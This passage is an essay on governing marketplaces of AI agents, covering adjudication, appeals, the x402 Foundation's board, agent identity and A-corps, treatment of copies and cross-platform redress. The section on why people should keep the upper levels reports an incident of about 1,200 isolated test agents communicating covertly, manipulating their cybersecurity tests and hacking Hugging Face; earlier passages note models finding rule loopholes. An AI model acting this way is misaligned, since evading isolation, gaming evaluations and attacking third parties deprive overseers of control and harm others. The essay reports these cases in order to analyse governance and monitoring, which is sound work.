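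But testing will not produce a finished rule. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five regulations, the model kept finding loopholes. Many of the added clauses banned the wording of a strategy but not the underlying method. A marketplace that patched its rules this way could end up with a hundred clauses that are hard for honest users to follow and that a persistent agent can still get around.

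Testing a draft for ambiguity takes fewer resources than searching it for ways to profit. The operator could ask several teams to code the same draft separately and compare the results. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people encoded Australia's Copyright Act and produced different programs unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Another study found that different deputies would have been elected in 2022 under two readings of Italy's electoral law. The drafters should rewrite each sentence that causes such a disagreement or deliberately leave it to a judge.

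Simulating a population is a more ambitious but less reliable option. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a society of language-model agents with its own lawmaking, courts and enforcement. They also asked 10,000 agents with realistic backgrounds whether they would commit a crime in a given situation. For one developed country, agents running on Qwen2.5 chose assault 0.25% of the time, almost exactly the country's recorded rate, while those running on Llama 3.3 chose it 12% of the time. A legislature testing a draft law this way would need to know which model was accurate. Qwen2.5's close match may be partly luck, because the chance of attacking someone during one bar fight differs from a country's rate of recorded assaults.

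### Code for the clear cases

*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that some but not all legal rules should become more formal. The obvious design for the marketplace is to let code decide the clear cases and send the rest to someone who can apply a standard. A job from a registered hospital with a patient's scan attached and a deadline within two hours would automatically go first. If the marketplace receives 1,000 priority requests a day and 950 are clear, judging the other 50 at 3 credits each costs 150 credits, compared with 3,000 for judging them all.

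The automatic part then becomes the best place to cheat, because nobody checks it. The operator could audit a random sample of the approvals, with fines for false claims large enough to make up for the ones the audits miss.

People also need a way to contest what the code decides. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) points out that if the algorithm is the law, people can't argue that an official applied it wrongly and can only object to the law itself. *The Automated State* (2024) cites failures of public systems in Arkansas, Michigan and the Netherlands. Michigan's program accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and when the state reviewed over 22,000 of its findings, about 93% were wrong. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over false accusations of child-benefit fraud.

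Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever an authority automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve some human slowness at another. For example, people should review the evidence if sensors detect offences automatically, and hear the appeals if a program imposes the penalties. The proposal has some merit because legislators wrote many penalties on the assumption that officers would catch only a few offenders and let some of those go. It is less convincing as a defence of inefficiency in general, since the discretion to let offenders go also lets officers favour people they like. Adding a reviewer may also achieve little, because people tend to trust a computer's decision even when they suspect a malfunction.

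An appeal has to be affordable. One common design on blockchains lets a result stand unless somebody challenges it within a set period and puts down a deposit, which they lose if the challenge fails. The deposit discourages frivolous complaints, but if it is 5 credits, the student who has 2 cannot complain. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speed-limit experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden said that appealing should be as easy as enforcing, a lesson he drew from automatic copyright removals on sites such as YouTube. For one-cent purchases, the operator could go further and reopen every similar case when one appeal succeeds.

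People who appeal also need to know what the code does and why. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) notes that a description of how a program works does not explain why its programmer interpreted the law as they did. Even getting the code can be difficult. In Spain, campaigners spent years in court seeking the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets an electricity discount, before the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2025.

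An AI adjudicator could make appeals cheap enough for small deals, and people may accept one more readily than critics expect. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. But an adjudicator that seems fair can still decide wrongly. Language models were much worse at filling gaps in contracts when the missing term was unusual, and code would pass unusual cases on to the adjudicator. A sensible arrangement would let a model decide small disputes and allow a further appeal to a person when the stakes are high or the case is new.

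The choice between a pause and an appeal depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. An appeal can return the student's 2 credits next week with little harm done, but it can't give a patient back the hours spent waiting for a scan, so a dispute over medical priority needs a decision before the job loses its place. The four-week hold on The DAO's ether helped its investors, but a competitor could trigger a pause just to delay a rival. The marketplace could let small payments through at once, hold large or unusual ones for an hour, and keep urgent medical jobs running while someone examines the claim.

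## Who writes the rules, who is bound and who can change them

If a marketplace lets a person settle disputed claims, someone must be able to appoint and replace that person. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, distinguished three levels of rules that help clarify who has such powers. Operational rules govern everyday dealings. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in those decisions and on what terms.

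| Level | A possible rule in the marketplace | What someone gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | The marketplace keeps a tenth of its hours for medical emergencies | A shorter wait |
| Collective-choice | A council can change that share by majority vote, with a month's notice | The power to alter the reserve |
| Constitutional | Hospitals, firms and students each elect a third of the council | The power to decide whose votes count |

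Users will mostly argue about the reserve itself, but anyone who wants to win that argument would gain more from controlling who sits on the council. If the advertising firm persuaded the operator to allot council seats according to spending, the large buyers could abolish the reserve a month later without breaking any rules.

### Why people should keep the upper levels

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* argues that people should choose the goals and the acceptable risks, and let agents work out how to pursue those goals. It opens with an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised attempts to manipulate the tests, and about 700 of them took part in hacking the AI company Hugging Face to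 get information about how the tests worked.

These agents tried to influence how people would judge them, although nobody had given them any authority over that. Agents with a formal vote on the rules would have an easier way to do so. But people made all the rules in those tests, and the agents still got round them. The incident is therefore at least as good an argument for better monitoring as for denying agents a vote.

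The stronger reason would hold even if agents behaved perfectly. Researchers could run identical populations of agents under two versions of the medical reserve and measure which one shortens delays. The result would be useful, but it couldn't settle whether shorter delays for the hospital justify longer ones for the student. People have to make that choice, and they have to answer to those it affects. The need for accountability is easy to forget, but without it the choice could fall to an operator who earns a fee on every sale.

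Human authority can also become a formality, as the low turnout in decentralised autonomous organisations suggests. If council members let their agents read each proposal and recommend a vote, they may end up approving whatever the agents suggest.

### Who sets the rules for agent payments

*AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that a 40-member industry body governed the standard agents use to spend money, while Washington had issued no rules of its own. The body is the x402 Foundation, and the standard is the x402 payment protocol. The Linux Foundation (2026), which launched the body in July, lists 17 premier members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Stripe and Coinbase, the company that created the protocol. It also lists 18 general members, many of them blockchain companies, and 5 associates. The list includes no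 consumer organisation.

The foundation's charter, which is part of the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, ties votes to membership fees.

| Membership | Yearly fee | Votes on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Premier (at most 20 members) | $200,000 | One each |
| General | $25,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | One for all general members together |
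| Associate (non-profits, open-source projects, government bodies) | None | None |

With July's membership, the premier members were entitled to 17 of the board's 18 votes. The board picks the general members' representative from the nominees. Amending the charter takes two-thirds of the board, or 12 votes, plus the Linux Foundation's approval, so the premier members would not need any general member's support. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) reported that PayPal got a seat in November by becoming a premier member.

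The board controls the budget and publicity, and it can set up programmes to certify that products conform to x402. But it has no power over the protocol's technical direction, which has a separate charter. The certification programmes could still matter a great deal if shops refused to deal with uncertified agents.

Card networks also have rules for disputed payments, and platforms try to decide which agents may enter, as Amazon did with Perplexity's. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), another industry body that works on standards for agents, announced 97 new members in February. They included American Express and Circle, which are both premier members of the x402 Foundation.

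American lawmakers have begun to take an interest in AI agents. In June, Senator Mark Warner was preparing a bill to regulate them, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026). On 2 December, members of the House of Representatives asked witnesses who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that the payments company FIS wanted this settled under the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent used. That would give customers a quick answer, but the answer would depend largely on rules that payment companies already know well and sometimes wrote.

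### For and against private standards

Industry bodies can move quickly. The x402 Foundation was announced in April and fully operational in July. Its members also know the subject, since a premier member must show a substantial investment in x402, such as two full-time engineers or support for the standard in its own payment network. A shared standard can save the student's agent from opening an account with every seller, and the Linux Foundation argues that neutral governance keeps users from being locked in to one company. Because x402 is open source, dissatisfied developers can copy it and start a rival version, as a minority of Ethereum's users did after The DAO.

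The argument against private standards is that the people who bear the losses have no vote. A consumer group that wanted its own seat on the x402 board would have to pay $200,000 a year and show that it was investing in the protocol. It could join for free as an associate, but would then need an invitation to attend a board meeting. Leaving is not much of a remedy either, because consumers gain little from switching to a rival protocol that no shop accepts.

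The charter contains some protection against capture. A group of related companies can have only one seat, and the board may not exclude applicants for unreasonable or discriminatory reasons. These provisions help competitors more than customers. There is no evidence here that members have bent the standard in their favour, only that they would face little opposition on the board if they tried.

How much it matters who writes a rule depends on what the rule affects. Engineers are the right people to choose the format of a payment message. But if the format has no way to request a refund, they have also decided, perhaps without noticing, who bears the loss when goods don't arrive. With each technical change, a standards body could publish who might lose money because of it and give those people a formal right to object.

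### Giving agents an identity

A rule can't bind an agent that can break it and return under a new name. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to tax and conscript them. American firms must register with a state to use its courts, but AI agents have no comparable system.

Private substitutes are already causing arguments. In August, Cloudflare announced wallets that would give agents a balance and a name, or "handle". InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported complaints that people were squatting on names while claiming a name was still the only feature that worked.

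Even measuring how much agents trade is hard without reliable identities. International Business Times cites Coinbase's figure of more than 160 million agent payments on the blockchain Base in June. Ling and colleagues counted fewer x402 payments there over 280 days, and classed most of them as fictitious or internal. The two counts may cover different kinds of payment, but an outsider can't easily check either against a list of real agents and their owners.

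One solution is to register every agent to a person or firm that is legally accountable for everything the agent does. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, takes a similar view of businesses in PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), saying that giving software the power to act does not make the software responsible.

Holding owners liable for whatever their agents do is simple, and it gives them a strong reason to be careful. But Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. It also usually limits a principal's liability to what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do, and that limit is difficult to apply to an agent told only to make $1 million. The alternative they describe is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, with its own assets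 that a court could seize.

Either way, the marketplace would have to decide how long to keep records of misconduct. Banning the student's agent for life because it once broke a contract by accident seems too harsh, while wiping its record every month would help cheats. In some economic models, erasing old records helps because buyers otherwise concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories. Forging records does more damage than erasing them. In one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants who can manipulate their records, but sometimes survives among those who stay for a medium length of time. A marketplace would also need a rule on whether agents may sell their records, since whoever buys a good record gets a reputation that another agent earned.

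### A company run by agents

Registration becomes harder when agents can copy themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's AI and send a cluster of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, and the surviving systems all deny responsibility.

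Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out the agents themselves, as lasting units with stable goals, so that penalising an agent will change its behaviour. They argue that thin identification is not enough because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews.

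For both, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and agents run. An A-corp can hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. It acts only when an agent presents its digital certificate, which anyone can check against a public registry in a fraction of a second. The registry could also list what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000 in one market before a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail.

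The registry provides thin identification by identifying the owner. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on the agents' need for money and computing power. If an agent shares the certificate with another agent that has different goals, the second agent may spend the A-corp's assets on those goals or commit a fraud that leads a court to seize the assets. This gives the agents in charge a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match theirs. Those that choose badly will run out of money and computing power. A court would never have to work out how many agents were inside the A-corp.

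This cleverly avoids a question nobody knows how to answer, but it works only if agents act to protect resources they will need later. An agent that can finish its task before the penalty arrives has little to lose, and in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, one agent kept committing crimes no matter what it lost as a result.

A more familiar weakness is that an A-corp may own too little. Suppose one with 30 credits can gain 50 from a fraud that costs the hospital 200, with an even chance of getting caught. Suppose also that its owner could not reasonably have prevented the fraud, and so isn't liable. If the A-corp escapes, it gains 50. If it gets caught, it loses the proceeds and its own 30 credits. On average it gains

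$$0.5 \times 50 - 0.5 \times 30 = 10.$$

If every A-corp had to hold at least 100 credits, the same fraud would lose 25 credits on average, but a student with 2 credits could not have an agent. Compulsory insurance might allow the student to have one, although insurers would then have a lot of influence over which agents may trade.

Honest traders would probably prefer to deal with registered A-corps, but Arbel and colleagues don't think this will be enough. Some people harmed by AI agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never chose to deal with them. Some agents will present false credentials, and sometimes the buyer and seller both want secrecy. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should require agents to show credentials in significant dealings and businesses to check them. A seller would normally learn which A-corp it was dealing with but not who owned it,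 much as a shop accepts a card without investigating the holder. There is some precedent for A-corps, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations as legal entities, but those that trade abroad would also need recognition from other countries.

### What the rules make of a copy

An A-corp groups any number of copies under one legal entity. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) explore other ways rules could treat copies, using a simulation with 16 route-planning providers and 8 customers. Each provider's planning skill is copied once, and the customers post 64 tasks that compete for four computing slots. They run the simulation three times, each with a different legal treatment of the copies.

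| What the copy counts as | Who owns the copied skill | Who must do the task | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Extra capacity under licence | The original provider | A temporary worker with no account | The original provider | 24 |
| A successor to the original | The copy | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the task | 40 |

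Under the licence, 64 temporary workers also appear, one for each task, and then vanish. A successor takes on the original's standing commitments but not its money. Yet the technical record is identical in all three runs, with the same routes, completion times and passed checks. Someone who saw only that record could not tell how many participants there were or whom the customers had paid.

Any rule that refers to participants depends on how they are counted. If each participant had a vote, the 8 customers would hold a third of the votes among 24 participants but only a fifth among 40. In an equal-budget market, a provider and its independent copy would receive two budgets instead of one. The checks that stop one person from posing as many in quadratic funding would not settle how to count the copy, because it is not pretending to be anyone else. How to treat a copy is therefore a constitutional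 question in Ostrom's sense, even if it first appears in a technical specification.

Liability would also differ, but Gurney and Morstatter don't test this because every task in their simulation succeeds. Suppose the hospital has paid for a job that fails. If the copy is an independent supplier, the hospital has a claim against a newcomer whose account may be empty. If the copy works under licence, the worker that owed the job has disappeared, and the hospital needs a rule that makes the original provider answerable. If the copy is a successor, the original shares the duty and may be able to pay. The simulation shows that each arrangement is consistent enough to run, but not which is more efficient or what incentives each would create.

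### Separating the agents' economy from the human one

If identity and liability rules fail, people could still limit how much damage spreads. Tomašev and colleagues call the agents' linked markets a "sandbox economy" and use "permeability" for how much events inside it affect the outside economy, and vice versa. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents could not book a real hotel room, while opening it completely would be the same as letting agents trade in the ordinary economy.

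Separating the listing of a price from the completion of a trade can limit the harm automated systems do, as two accidents show. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) recounts how two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology book was listed at $23,698,655.93. The absurd price did little harm because it was only a listing. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trades went through. According to Hadfield and Koh, automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share values within 15 minutes, though the market largely recovered soon afterwards.

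A special currency for agents could partly insulate the ordinary economy from the agents' market if people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose the marketplace lets each user convert at most 1,000 credits a day into dollars. If a faulty agent wrongly earns a million credits, its owner can withdraw only 1,000 that day, which gives people time to notice the error. But a hospital would need five days to convert 5,000 credits into dollars for equipment. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that higher-risk industries could test agents in a sealed environment first.

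No single marketplace can maintain such a boundary. If one operator limits withdrawals and its competitor doesn't, sellers who want dollars will move to the competitor. The careful operator loses their fees, and the outside economy is as exposed as before. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe permeability as a collective property. It results from everyone's choices, and changing it requires many parties to act together.

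A government could impose a common limit on every marketplace in its territory, which would help more than a voluntary agreement. But agents could still trade with marketplaces abroad, or use their credits to buy goods that their owners resell for dollars. The existing boundary between agents' markets and the wider economy is also weak, because x402 payments typically settle in a token that tracks the dollar. Insulating agents' markets now would mean persuading people to exchange money they can spend anywhere for credits with restricted uses.

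### Changing the rules

Even a fair rule can go out of date. Suppose a new disease breaks out and the most urgent computing jobs come from university laboratories rather than hospitals. If the marketplace's definition of a medical emergency excludes those jobs, someone must be able to change the definition quickly.

Rules that are easy to change adapt well but are also easy to capture. Requiring a two-thirds majority protects minorities, but also anyone who benefits from an outdated rule. On a board with 18 votes, any 7 can block an amendment that needs 12. One compromise, based on Ostrom's levels, is to let the council add laboratories to the list quickly but require much broader consent to change who sits on the council. An emergency change could also expire after three months unless the council renews it, so that the people who want to keep it have to make their case.

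Users must also know which version of a rule applied when they made a deal. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents, publishes its rules as a numbered, machine-readable constitution and records decisions in a public log. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, whose author runs the journal, presents it as an illustration of rules that people can inspect and revise. The paper recommends treating each reform as an experiment, because agents may respond to a new rule in ways nobody intended. For example, if they earn credits for reviewing one another's work, they may produce many superficial reviews.

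Amending a written rule may also leave behaviour unchanged. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. The agents settled on shared names without instructions, and a group could strongly favour a name that none of its members favoured individually. Agents that trade with one another could also converge on standard terms, such as no refunds after an hour. A principal who authorises an agent to make a deal is bound by it, even though nobody authorised the terms that became standard across thousands of deals. The council would have no rule to repeal, but it could replace this convention with a compulsory refund period.

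### Redress across several platforms

Existing payment rules are best suited to a single purchase that the customer didn't authorise. Even then, a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what its user allowed, as PYMNTS reports in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate could supply that information. Harm that builds up over many payments is harder to detect. For example, the controls in Cloudflare's planned wallets limit single payments but not sequences of them, according to InfoQ.

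Suppose the price of computing doubles in an afternoon on three marketplaces because the agents on each react to prices on the other two. The hospital pays twice as much to analyse its scans. No agent exceeded its authority, and each operator enforced its own rules. When the hospital complains, each operator can truthfully reply that prices rose elsewhere too. Baronchelli thinks a few platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He rejects a single ruler over all of them and prefers to divide powers among several institutions, as ordinary markets do.

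A division of powers would have to give someone authority over the whole chain of events. A shared registry could help investigators find the agents' owners, and common records could show the order in which prices moved, though neither would compensate the hospital. A competition authority such as Britain's CMA could investigate the whole market, but too slowly to help a hospital that needs its scans immediately.

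The marketplaces could also pay into a common compensation fund in proportion to their sales. The hospital would then have to show that it had suffered a recognised kind of loss, but not which agent had started the price rise. Careful marketplaces would help pay for losses caused by careless ones, so marketplaces that keep appearing in claims should contribute at a higher rate. Somebody would also have to decide which losses count, since a price may double because of a malfunction or a shortage of computers. If the marketplaces alone appointed that person, the companies that had profited from the higher prices would in effect be judging the hospital's claim.
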